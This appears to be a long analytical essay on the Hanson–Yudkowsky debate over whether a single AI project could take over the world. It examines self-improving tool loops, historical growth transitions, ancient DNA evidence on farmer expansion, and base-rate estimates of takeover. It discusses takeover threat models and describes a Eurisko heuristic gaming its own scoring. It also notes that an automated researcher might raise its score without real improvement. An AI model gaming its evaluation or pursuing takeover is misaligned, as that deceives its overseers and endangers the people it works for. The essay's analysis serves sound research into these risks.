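The two explanations are compatible, and later history offers a rough way to weigh them. If the lack of a community had been the only obstacle, we might expect a burst of progress once millions of people had refined these tools. In the decade after 1995, when email and the web reached most offices, American labour productivity grew by about 3 percent a year, close to its rate in the 1950s and 1960s. This suggests that the tools fed back only weakly into further progress, even after thousands of small insights had gone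 into them. It doesn't refute Hanson, who never predicted a burst from office software.

Engelbart's management and his loss of funding may explain why his laboratory closed, but they probably don't explain why it failed to dominate anything. PARC had much more money and many of the same people, but its attempt to build its own version of NLS failed, and other companies made most of the profit from the ideas that succeeded.

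### The arithmetic of a loop

Yudkowsky described these loops with a number, k, that he borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For tools, k is a carry-over factor, the size of the gain in one round of improvement as a fraction of the gain in the round before. If the first gain is g and k stays constant, the total gain is

g + gk + gk² + gk³ + … = g/(1 − k), as long as k is less than 1.

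His example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Someone can run it on its own code, and the faster compiler can then find a few more improvements in the same time. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster and k is 0.2. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, but never passes 25 percent, which is the first gain multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

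Yudkowsky imagined a team like Engelbart's making a 50 percent gain in productivity, which leads to a further gain of 10 percent and then one of 1 percent. The total of 61 percent would be excellent for a firm but far too little to overtake a world with a thousand times as many brains. In this example, k falls from 0.2 to 0.1 as the team uses up the easy improvements. The table shows what happens to the same 50 percent gain if k stays constant.

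| Carry-over factor k | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 326% | 497% | 500% |
| 1.0 | 500% | 2,500% | None |
| 1.1 | 797% | About 58,000% | None |

At k = 1 each round adds as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Above 1 each round adds more than the one before, so even a small first gain eventually becomes enormous. But the last three rows are not very far apart after ten rounds, so someone who had only noisy measurements of the early rounds could easily mistake a loop that will die out for one that will not.

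Growth can be slow even when k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942 with a k of about 1.0006, so its output took more than 1,100 generations of neutrons to double. That was about two minutes, because each generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second. A toolmaker with the same k who made new tools once a year would need more than 1,100 years to double its output.

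A small in-house share lowers k further. Suppose a group produces 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it becomes 50 percent more productive, its overall rate of progress rises by only 0.5 percent, which Yudkowsky thought would be too small to notice. To reach k = 1, each improvement would have to lead to a hundred times as much further improvement in the group's own work. A group that produced half of its progress would need only twice as much. Secrecy doesn't solve this problem, because it only lets a firm keep a small advantage on top of the progress it gets from outside, as it does for every company that hides its source code.

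A loop with k below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal if new ideas keep arriving from elsewhere. At k = 0.5, it doubles the value of every new idea, and so doubles the rate of progress for as long as the ideas keep coming. An observer would see fast, steady growth without an explosion.

### Machine tools

The first good machine tools depended on one another, as Hanson's lathes and screws do. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built a lathe in London that cut screws accurately. A long screw inside such a lathe guides the cutter, and any error in it reappears in the screws the lathe makes. Maudslay could correct a screw by hand, install it as the new guide, and cut better ones. Joseph Whitworth, who worked for him in the 1820s, later promoted a way to make flat metal surfaces by comparing three plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots. Three plates can all fit one another only if they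 are flat, whereas two can also fit if one bulges and the other is hollow. Toolmakers then used flat plates as references to build more accurate machines.

The gains could be very large. Whitworth said that finishing a square foot of cast iron had cost 12 shillings in labour thirty years earlier, when workers chipped and filed it by hand, and that by 1856 a planing machine did it for less than a penny. That is an improvement of more than 140 times, or a doubling about every four years, compared with decades for the muskets of the previous century. Machines did this operation especially well, so the gain was surely far above the average for engineering.

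Maudslay and Whitworth became prosperous and famous, but neither came to dominate British industry, let alone the world's. Maudslay's best workers left and founded competing firms. Whitworth published his methods and spent years persuading other manufacturers to adopt a standard screw thread. Parliament tried to keep the know-how in the country by banning skilled artisans from emigrating (until 1824) and restricting exports of machinery (until 1843). Even so, by the 1850s the Americans were ahead in some kinds of machinery, and the British government bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield.

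The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg studied the American side of this industry in a 1963 article covering 1840 to 1910. He noticed that the makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold very different products but had similar problems in cutting and grinding metal. A specialist toolmaker could solve a problem for one of them and then sell the solution to the others. In the early 1860s, for example, Brown & Sharpe of Rhode Island built a new milling machine for a musket maker, to cut the grooves in drills. The company soon sold the machine to manufacturers of many other goods.

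Rosenberg's account supports Hanson better than Engelbart's story does. The toolmakers learned what to improve from their customers, and each new industry brought them problems they would not have thought of. A toolmaker who kept his best machines for himself, as UberTool planned to do, would have lost both the income from selling them and the lessons from customers. Selling machines made the toolmaking industry as a whole very inventive, but it also spread the gains across every industry that bought them.

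### Computers that design chips

Engineers drew the first microprocessors by hand, with a few thousand transistors each. Nobody could lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors that way, so engineers design each new generation on computers that contain earlier chips. The design software also improves, partly because faster computers let it simulate and compare more designs. Chips are one of the clearest examples of people using a tool to build a better version of it, and they have been doing so for about half a century.

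Much of the know-how spread early. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote SPICE, a program that simulates a circuit before anyone manufactures it, and distributed it almost for free. A few firms, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence, now sell design software to nearly every chip company, but their sales equal only a few percent of the chip industry's revenue. Most of the gain has probably gone to computer buyers, through lower prices and better performance.

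Manufacturing has spread much less. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A firm can therefore keep a near-monopoly on one step of a loop for years. But neither company has taken over the rest of the loop, because ASML buys its parts from thousands of suppliers and TSMC mostly makes chips that other companies design.

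The design tools also had limits. In the 1990s the industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 percent a year, while the number each designer could handle was growing by 21 percent. Growth of 21 percent a year is very fast by ordinary economic standards and doubles output per designer in under four years, but chip companies still had to hire more designers to keep up. They also had to develop new manufacturing processes, build factories and test the results, so a new generation of chips took about two years however quickly the software ran.

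Google has brought more of this loop inside one company. It has used an AI program to help arrange the components on several generations of the chips it runs AI on. Other researchers dispute how much better the program is than existing software and human experts. Arranging components is only one of many steps in producing a chip, and Google depends on other companies to manufacture its chips.

### Eurisko

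Engelbart and the toolmakers relied on people to improve their tools. Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that was an attempt to automate that work. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", to search for good designs. It could also apply heuristics to other heuristics, including the ones that produced new heuristics. Yudkowsky called it more recursive, in an important sense, than human beings or natural selection. In 2008 he thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

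Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered its fleets in the American championship in 1981 and 1982 and won both times, the second time under changed rules. The first fleet was a swarm of slow, heavily armoured ships that experienced players thought absurd. Lenat had helped by regularly looking through the program's results and throwing out the bad ideas. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone.

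Outsiders had little chance to check how far Eurisko had improved itself, because Lenat published articles about it but did not release its code. Nobody reproduced his results. Problems with his earlier program AM, which searched for mathematical concepts, also raised some suspicion. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found discrepancies between his published account of AM and the program itself. The same year, Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown conceded that AM had owed much of its success to its programming language, Lisp. Simple mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so small changes to the code often produced other meaningful ideas. This stopped working as the ideas became more complicated.

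Heuristics were a harder case because a small change to a long rule usually ruins it. Lenat said most of the conceptual effort in Eurisko went into finding a way to write heuristics that could modify one another without breaking. That helped for a time, but the improvements led to too few new ones, and Eurisko stalled. Apart from Lenat's help, its in-house share was close to 100 percent, but k was still below 1.

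Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stalled because it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. It changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules. Lenat decided it lacked ordinary knowledge of the world and spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky called this a waste of Lenat's life. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had not explained why it was wrong.

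Eurisko's method for scoring its own improvements was also unreliable. It scored each heuristic and gave higher scores to those that had helped create valuable ones. One heuristic rose to the top by adding its own name to the list of creators whenever another heuristic did well, and Lenat had to intervene. A program that scores its own improvements can appear to make rapid progress without getting better at the task, unless something outside the program checks the results.

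### What would be different for an automated researcher

Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure would not apply to an AI system that could do all of a researcher's work, including having the ideas. He wrote that it would be a different story if UberTool were a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual labour. But his explanation would still apply to a system that did only part of the work. If AI did 90 percent of a research project instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster.

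Hanson's explanation is harder to assess. Thousands of copies of an automated researcher could make many small improvements without a large human community, which would raise the share of improvements made in-house. But the copies might share the same blind spots, and Brown & Sharpe learned things from musket makers that it would not have learned from more staff of its own. AI research may need less outside knowledge than machine tools did, because a laboratory can test many ideas on its own computers. The laboratory would probably need more outside knowledge to make products for the rest of the economy.

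The delays in the chip loop would also remain. A faster researcher would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and a better chip design would still have to be made in somebody's factory. An AI project could avoid some of these delays by improving only its software, but it would then have to keep finding ways to improve that software on the same hardware.

Automated researchers would mostly avoid Engelbart's personnel problems, because copies of a program can't quit as members of his staff did when they left for Xerox, though the people who run the programs still can. Lenat's problem of missing knowledge is also much smaller now, because today's AI systems learn a great deal about the world from text. His scoring problem would be harder to eliminate, because an automated researcher also needs a measure of improvement and may find ways to raise its score without improving anything.

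## Who gained when growth sped up

Most loops of tools improving tools either die out, as Engelbart's and Lenat's did, or spread their gains across an industry, as the machine-tool makers' did. But a very few innovations changed how fast the whole human economy grew, and Hanson uses these as a second source of base rates. In each case, some people took up the new way of living first, and we can ask how much of the world that followed ended up with them or their descendants.

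### The growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of economic history with a few numbers. He started from economic historian Brad DeLong's history of world output. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so DeLong estimated it from population, which is a fair guide as long as people live near subsistence and extra food mostly supports more people. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The series has 54 data points.

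He then looked for a small set of exponential curves, each with its own constant doubling time, that would add up to this history. Four curves fitted well, with an average error of 1.8 percent. But one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he tried three curves and a more flexible way of combining them:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

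Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a controls how sharply one gives way to the other. At a = 1 the formula adds x and y. If a is large, the total follows the larger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly. If a is close to zero, the two blend over a long time. Hanson prefers this version, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and an average error of 1.7 percent.

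| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | About 16, of brain size |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The value of a came out at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a sharp switch, and 0.094 for industry, a very gradual one. The gradual switch to industry is why the table has it taking over only in 2020, and why its doubling time is so much shorter than the 15 years or so Hanson gives for the actual economy. On his reading, the world was still in the middle of the change and growth should have kept accelerating, but so far it hasn't. World output has grown by roughly 3 to 3.5 percent a year since 2000, so it doubles in about twenty years or a little more.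 Hanson conceded in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that growth had been fairly steady since 1950, with little sign of a recent acceleration.

Very few of Hanson's 54 data points describe the foraging mode. The population doubled between eight and nine times as it grew from 10,000 to about 4 million at the start of farming, and dividing two million years by that number alone gives something close to his doubling time. The output series contains only two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. To get a third, Hanson has to include the growth of animal brains, which he admits isn't obviously growth in output. Growth may also have kept accelerating without distinct modes. Hanson tested the simplest curve of that kind, which fitted much worse than his modes (an average error of 10 percent) and predicted that the economy would become infinite in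 2004.

He tested the method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, mostly because it dated the arrival of industry too late.

Hanson bases his forecast of the next transition on these few numbers. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. In IEEE Spectrum, he assumes another jump of that size and gets a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so his shorter range appears to start from the six-year doubling time that the world has yet to reach. Hanson was not very confident in the forecast. In an exchange that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the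 series failed to continue, and Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

### Hanson's four cases

A growth curve for the whole world can't show which groups grew. In a June 2008 blog post, *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson asked how much the pioneers of each transition gained relative to everyone else.

Hanson begins with multicellular life, writing that a probably tiny lineage soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. One reader objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the very small part of life that humans find interesting to look at. A bigger problem is that plants, animals and fungi became multicellular independently, so the transition had several winners. The claim is safer if it is limited to animals, and Hanson usually lists animal brains first.

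We don't know how many early humans first had whatever made human brains special. But our ancestors later went through bottlenecks, in which Hanson says at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone alive today. He adds that later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones, and that groups of about seventy people colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Later genetic work broadly supports him on displacement, since people outside Africa get only about 2 percent of their ancestry from Neanderthals. The bottlenecks and the small founding groups are weaker evidence of a first mover's advantage. A bottleneck shows that few people left descendants, which could be because a drought killed the others, and the first people to reach Polynesia had nobody there to displace.

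The farmers' advantage was "not as overwhelming as before". Hanson estimates that invading farmers contributed 20 to 50 percent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and that the rest came from locals who learned the new techniques fast enough to survive.

For industry the advantage seems smaller again. Hanson gives western Europe about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500 and about 4 percent today. Many descendants of those Europeans live elsewhere, but he thinks it unlikely that more than half of the people now alive descend from them. He concludes that they increased their share by a factor of less than 2.5. (Going from 18 percent to 50 would be a factor of 2.8, but nothing much hangs on that.)

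So first movers gained less each time, and Hanson asks whether we dare hope that the pattern will continue.

I think the pattern is less secure than the list makes it look, for two reasons that have nothing to do with newer data.

The farming figure of 20 to 50 percent is a share of the later population, while the industry figure of 2.5 is the ratio of a later share to an earlier one. The two groups' final shares were about the same, at 20 to 50 percent for the farmers and "less than half" for the western Europeans. But the farmers multiplied their share by much more, because they started as a tiny part of humanity and the western Europeans did not.

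Luck also makes the winners in older cases look bigger than they were. Family lines die out by accident as well as by defeat, and over enough generations nearly all of them do. Hanson had just written about this, calling it the natural genocide effect, and says he is interested only in the extra inequality that comes from adopting a growth mode early. But we can't tell from a bottleneck or a common ancestor how much was due to advantage and how much to chance, and in the older cases there was far more time for lines to die out by chance.

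### What ancient DNA did to the farming figure

When Hanson wrote, geneticists had little more than DNA from living people and some short stretches of DNA from old bones. Since about 2015 they have read whole genomes from many ancient skeletons, and the results for Europe are far from 20 to 50 percent.

Early farmers from Anatolia accounted for more than 75 percent of ancestry across Europe by the end of the change to farming, according to evidence used in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025). The researchers wanted to know how often foragers had learned to farm. Their simplest model is a strip of land 3,000 km long, with farmers on the first 200 km and foragers, at a twentieth of the farmers' density, on the rest. Both groups multiply and move around, and foragers sometimes take up farming when they meet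 farmers. If foragers learn easily, farming spreads across the strip but the original farmers' genes mostly don't, because converted foragers fill the land before the farmers' descendants reach it.

The team then built a more detailed simulation, in which individuals move, mate, compete for food and die on a map, and compared it with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. The two matched only if farmers and foragers mated almost entirely within their own groups and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any year. Earlier researchers had tried to estimate how much foragers learned from farmers by using the speed at which farming advanced, about a kilometre a year. Their estimates of the share of that speed due to learning ranged from none to about 40 percent. LaPolice and colleagues found that farming advances at nearly the same speed with or without such learning,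 which explains why the estimates were so far apart.

Britain was an even more extreme case. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and Booth, 2019) examined the arrival of farming there around 4000 BC. ZME Science (2019) quotes its conclusion that immigrants "overwhelmingly" brought farming and that local foragers were not the main adopters. The sample included only six of those foragers, so the study could have missed small pockets of mixing. In Denmark, foragers lived north of farming societies for more than a thousand years and traded with them. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that when farmers arrived, about 5,900 years ago, the change was abrupt and the foragers contributed little to the later population.

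Those farmers then lost most of what they had gained. After about a thousand years in Denmark, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced them just as quickly. Something similar happened in Britain from around 2450 BC, when Beaker pottery arrived from the Continent. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, report that newcomers replaced 93 percent of the gene pool within a few centuries. They acknowledge that archaeologists may have mostly sampled immigrants' graves, since many locals cremated their dead. But if that were the whole explanation, the older ancestry should have reappeared in later generations, and it didn't. They also see signs that the farming population had already shrunk, which would have left land free and may explain why there is so little evidence of fighting.

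The newcomers in the Bronze Age replacement had no new growth mode. They farmed and herded, as the people before them had done, and world growth did not speed up when they arrived. So a group can take over nearly all of a region's ancestry without being a first mover in Hanson's sense. The pottery also spread through Iberia, although *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* reports that most people there had negligible steppe ancestry. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports that newcomers to Orkney replaced much of the population but the old male lines survived. Genes and know-how can spread together or separately, so the spread of one is not reliable evidence that the other spread too.

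A high share of ancestry also doesn't show that the farmers were violent or even especially powerful. With twenty farmers to every forager, all the foragers in a district could have joined a fully settled farming community on equal terms and still made up only about 5 percent of it.

Hanson's figure is therefore much too low for Europe, and so is his estimate of how readily the locals learned. The first mover's share falls from perhaps 98 percent for the early humans who displaced the Neanderthals to somewhere above 75 percent for the European farmers, which is weak evidence of a decline. The evidence is stronger worldwide. People in China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes began farming on their own, so no single farming population could take everything. Even in the Near East, the first farmers were several genetically distinct groups, and the foragers of Anatolia took up farming themselves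 before their descendants carried it into Europe. The first farmers spread at a kilometre a year, too slowly to reach most of the world before other people started farming independently.

### Measuring the industrial lead

One reader of Hanson's post complained that the inequalities that matter are in power, "as vague as that is", not in numbers of descendants. This seems right, and it affects the industrial case most. Rich families in industrial countries chose to have fewer children, so if we counted descendants, western Europe would seem to have gained little, however much power it had.

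Hanson granted that the gain was larger when measured by output. The table gives some alternative measures. The population and output figures come from Angus Maddison's estimates, the manufacturing figures from the historian Paul Bairoch's, and the land figure from Hoffman. All the early figures are rough.

| Share of the world total | Before | At its peak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, population | 13% (1500) | 15% (1870) | 1.1 times |
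| Western Europe, output | 18% (1500) | 34% (1870) | 1.9 times |
| All Europe, manufacturing | 23% (1750) | 62% (1900) | 2.7 times |
| European powers, land controlled | 35% (1800) | 84% (1914) | 2.4 times |
| Britain, output | 3% (1700) | 9% (1870) | 3 times |
| Britain, manufacturing | 2% (1750) | 23% (1880) | 12 times |

Maddison puts western Europe's share of world population in 1500 at 13 percent, well below Hanson's 18 percent. Hanson may have mistakenly used Maddison's figure for the region's share of world output, which is 18 percent, or he may have defined western Europe more broadly.

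The result depends more on who counts as the first mover than on what is measured. Europe as a bloc gained by a factor of one to three on every measure, which fits Hanson's claim of a modest advantage fairly well. Britain, where the industrial revolution began, had about a fortieth of the world's people at the time and multiplied its share of manufacturing twelvefold in 130 years. Large blocs also have less room to gain, because a group that already has 35 percent of something cannot triple its share.

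Industrial power could explain only the increase in territory after 1800. Hardly any of these gains lasted. Most of the colonies were independent by the 1970s, and Britain's share of world manufacturing is back to about 2 percent. But an AI project that held a quarter of the world's industry for a few decades would still alarm most people, even if its share later fell.

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person whether the first movers of an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions had. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson's count of descendants is a poor substitute for a measure of control. We have no way of knowing what fraction of the world the first farmers controlled,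 or whether "control" would have meant anything to them.

### Why the advantage might shrink

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* offers three possible reasons for the decline. One is that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. Suppose that pioneers keep their lead for a tenth of a doubling time, and that it lets them leave 1 percent more descendants per generation than everyone else. With generations of 25 years, a tenth of a foraging doubling is about 900 generations, which would multiply the pioneers' numbers relative to everyone else's by more than 7,000. A tenth of a farming doubling is less than four generations, which would raise their relative numbers by about 4 percent. A tenth of an industrial doubling is a year and a half, much less than one generation.

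This depends on the lead lasting some fixed fraction of a doubling time, but in Europe farming's lead lasted more than three doublings. Farming took about 3,000 years to spread 3,000 km, and throughout that time there were foragers ahead of it who hadn't copied it. Hanson also warns that this explanation is sensitive to changes in generation time. Software can copy itself in minutes, so even if the economy doubled every two weeks, each doubling could span a great many generations of AI systems.

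His next explanation is that people have become better at sharing information. An animal can't share a useful mutation with its rivals, so the mutation spreads only as its descendants displace theirs, whereas people can copy a plough or a steam engine. In a later post in the debate, Hanson attributed the smaller inequality of farming and industry mainly to information becoming "much leakier". Japan supports this explanation, since it industrialised within a few decades of deciding to, with very few European settlers. The European foragers are a problem for it. They could have learned to farm from their neighbours, and in Denmark they had a thousand years to do it, but very few seem to have tried, so being able to share an innovation evidently doesn't ensure that others will adopt it. Another reader pointed out that farming and industrial techniques are hard to hide, whereas a company can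 keep an AI system's code on its own servers, though how well AI developers keep their secrets in practice is a separate question.

The last explanation is interdependence. Groups that need one another's goods can't easily displace one another, so a pioneer's suppliers and customers rise with it. Hanson's example is Britain, which gained little relative to the rest of western Europe, while western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. This is true only in the long run. On Maddison's figures, Britain's share of western Europe's output rose from about an eighth in 1700 to over a quarter in 1870, then began to fall. Trade also didn't protect everyone. China and India both traded with Europe, but Bairoch estimates that their combined share of world manufacturing fell from 57 percent in 1750 to 8 percent in 1900.

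Hanson considered the trends towards sharing and interdependence fairly robust, and concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". The evidence that sharing increased is decent over the whole span from animals to industry, where the change is enormous, but poor between any two neighbouring stages.

### The replicator and the brain

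Yudkowsky thought Hanson was looking at the wrong transitions. He had in mind two takeovers, by the first self-copying molecules and by the human brain, in which a single lineage took nearly everything.

Yudkowsky described the earlier of the two, the origin of life, in *The First World Takeover* (2008). For billions of years after the Big Bang, he wrote, nothing in the universe carried out a cumulative search. A star that burned for longer than others did not pass on what made it last, so new stars had about the same chance of lasting as earlier ones. Then, somewhere, a molecule or a ring of chemical reactions began to make copies of itself. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that the chance of finding such a pattern by accident was 10⁻³⁰. If it made ten billion copies, that chance rose to 10⁻²⁰. But he thinks the mistakes in copying mattered much more than the copying itself. Some of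 the faulty copies were better at copying, so they became more common, and mistakes in copying them produced further variants. Everything now alive descends from that beginning, and no other molecule on the early Earth had a comparable influence on what followed.

Nobody could have foreseen this by extending an earlier trend, because nothing like it had happened before. Yudkowsky imagines that if he had watched the first replicator, he would have expected it to spread to the edge of its tidal pool and stop.

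The human brain fits his argument too, and Hanson's own data help show why. The largest animal brains had been doubling in size every 34 million years for over half a billion years. Someone who extended that trend could have predicted a brain about as big as ours, but not that humans would soon be able to out-design evolution. Yudkowsky illustrates this ability by comparing a gun with a lion's paws.

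Hanson accepted this history, and had himself written that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other. The two men agree that the oldest transitions were the most unequal, but disagree about why. Hanson thought it was because rivals could not copy the winner. Yudkowsky pointed to cumulative advantage and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought these explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. If Hanson is right, there is little risk of a repeat in a world where ideas spread through publications, trade and engineers changing jobs. If Yudkowsky is right, the risk depends on how strongly the new system can improve itself, and we can learn very little from the farmers and manufacturers, because neither had redesigned the minds doing the inventing.

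Tyrrell, a reader of the post, found a weak point in the analogy. No model of the universe that could have existed before the first replicator would have predicted it. But Hanson already expects a transition as large as the earlier ones, and he has a definite idea of how it would happen, through software copies of human brains. If we can already see roughly what is coming, we aren't in the position of Yudkowsky's imaginary observer, and the replicator gives us less reason to discard our existing models. This is a fair objection to using the origin of life to show that forecasts are useless, but it doesn't affect the observation that a total takeover has happened.

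We also need to ask whether either case counts against Hanson's claim about small teams. The first replicator was certainly small, and it ended up with as much power as anything ever has, though we don't know how quickly it spread. It also loosely passes the causal test, because better copying led to better copiers. But it had no living rivals, so its success doesn't show how well it could compete, and it had no tools apart from itself.

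The human brain is the better precedent. The population that first had it was a tiny part of the living world, had rivals, and used tools to make better tools, from stone hammers onwards. But its rise was slow by human standards. Two million years is short compared with the 34 million it used to take animal brains to double in size, yet after nearly all of that time there were still only about 4 million people. Most of humanity's dominance over other animals came later, with farming and industry, after thousands of generations had built up knowledge and passed it on. The whole species took part in this loop of improvement, and there is no sign that any one band of early humans ever had it to itself.

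## What a record of no cases can show

Even if Hanson is right that nothing in history counts as a precedent, a takeover by an AI project might still be quite likely, because how much a record without cases can show depends on how many chances there were for one to occur. Surgeons have the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warned those who claimed a mortality of zero that a disaster they had not yet seen could still happen. Zero deaths in ten operations is much weaker evidence of safety than zero deaths in a thousand.

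### Two formulas

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. In our case, let p be the chance of a takeover in each trial. Each trial without a takeover makes high values of p less credible, and after n of them the average of the remaining possibilities is

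1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession for an event that has never happened. It adds two imaginary trials to the record, one with a takeover and one without, so the estimate never falls to zero.

The other formula gives an upper bound. If the true chance is p, then n trials have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing without a case. Statisticians find the value of p at which this falls to 5 percent, which is

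1 − 0.05^(1/n),

and regard higher values as hard to reconcile with the record. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend for series of more than 30 patients. With three trials that shortcut gives a useless 100 percent, while the exact bound is about 63 percent.

Both formulas assume that p is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. Laplace's rule also assumes that we know nothing else about p. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example in which these assumptions fail. If we treat each year of life as a trial, the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11 in 12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81 in 82 chance.

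People sometimes treat the upper bound as an estimate, which can be a serious mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The upper bound on its risk is 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But if we expected beforehand that the new agent would be about as risky as the old one, the estimate for the next patient is only 0.022 percent. Similarly, three trials without a takeover don't rule out a 63 percent chance of one, but they don't make it plausible either.

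Laplace's estimate is very uncertain when there are few trials. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) adds error bars to the estimate, and for a die we know nothing about, they are almost as large as the estimate itself. The same calculation for three trials without a takeover gives 20 percent, plus or minus 16 percentage points.

### What counts as a chance

Choosing n is harder than doing the arithmetic, and the table shows how much the answer depends on n. The last two counts are guesses, because nobody has made a list.

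| What counts as a chance | Number | Laplace's estimate for the next one | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attempts, if only Engelbart and Lenat made any | 2 | 25% | 78% |
| Growth transitions (humans, farming, industry) | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Clusters of mutually improving tools | 100 | 1% | 3% |
| Toolmaking firms | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

Hanson's 2008 estimate was below 1 percent. We would need at least 99 independent chances to get a figure that low from Laplace's rule alone, and 299 to get the upper bound below 1 percent.

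Growth transitions are the closest in size to the change that Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect from AI. Adding animal brains as a fourth trial, as Hanson does, lowers the estimate only from 20 to 17 percent. But if the first humans did carry out a takeover, which is disputed, the record has one success in three trials, and Laplace's rule gives 40 percent instead of 20. With a hundred trials, one success would raise the estimate only from 1 to 2 percent.

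Firms are far more numerous, but very few have had a realistic chance of taking over anything. A bakery that buys a better oven, for example, hasn't tested Hanson's claim. Still, it seems wrong to ignore firms that never tried, because an entrepreneur who noticed a strong loop would have had good reason to pursue it. The shortage of attempts is therefore weak evidence that strong loops are rare.

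Tool clusters seem to be the fairest unit, since Hanson's question is about tools that improve one another. But the boundaries between clusters are unclear. Lathes, planing machines and milling machines, for example, could count as three clusters or one.

Counting years also requires a decision, because the result depends on how long each trial lasts. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. They have the same data, but before seeing it Ada gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance and Byron gave it 1 in 11.

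Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is t/(T + t). We still have to choose a starting date. If we start 10,000 years ago, with early farming, the chance of a takeover in the next century is about 1 percent. It is about 31 percent if we start with Maudslay's lathe around 1800, and 61 percent if we start with Engelbart's report of 1962. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula performs badly when the record is short and we already have reason to expect a long wait, so the last figure deserves little weight.

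The chance of a takeover also depends on how many attempts are still to come. After a hundred failed clusters, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 1 percent. But Hanson's estimate seems to cover any AI project that might succeed, and there could be many. If fifty projects each count as a new trial, the rule gives a 33 percent chance that at least one of them takes over.

A hundred clusters are also not a hundred independent trials. Engelbart's laboratory and Xerox PARC shared staff and ideas, and several of Maudslay's competitors had learned the trade from him. Survey researchers use a rough correction for this. If any two trials have a correlation of ρ, then n trials count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces a hundred clusters to about nine independent trials, which raises Laplace's estimate to 9 percent.

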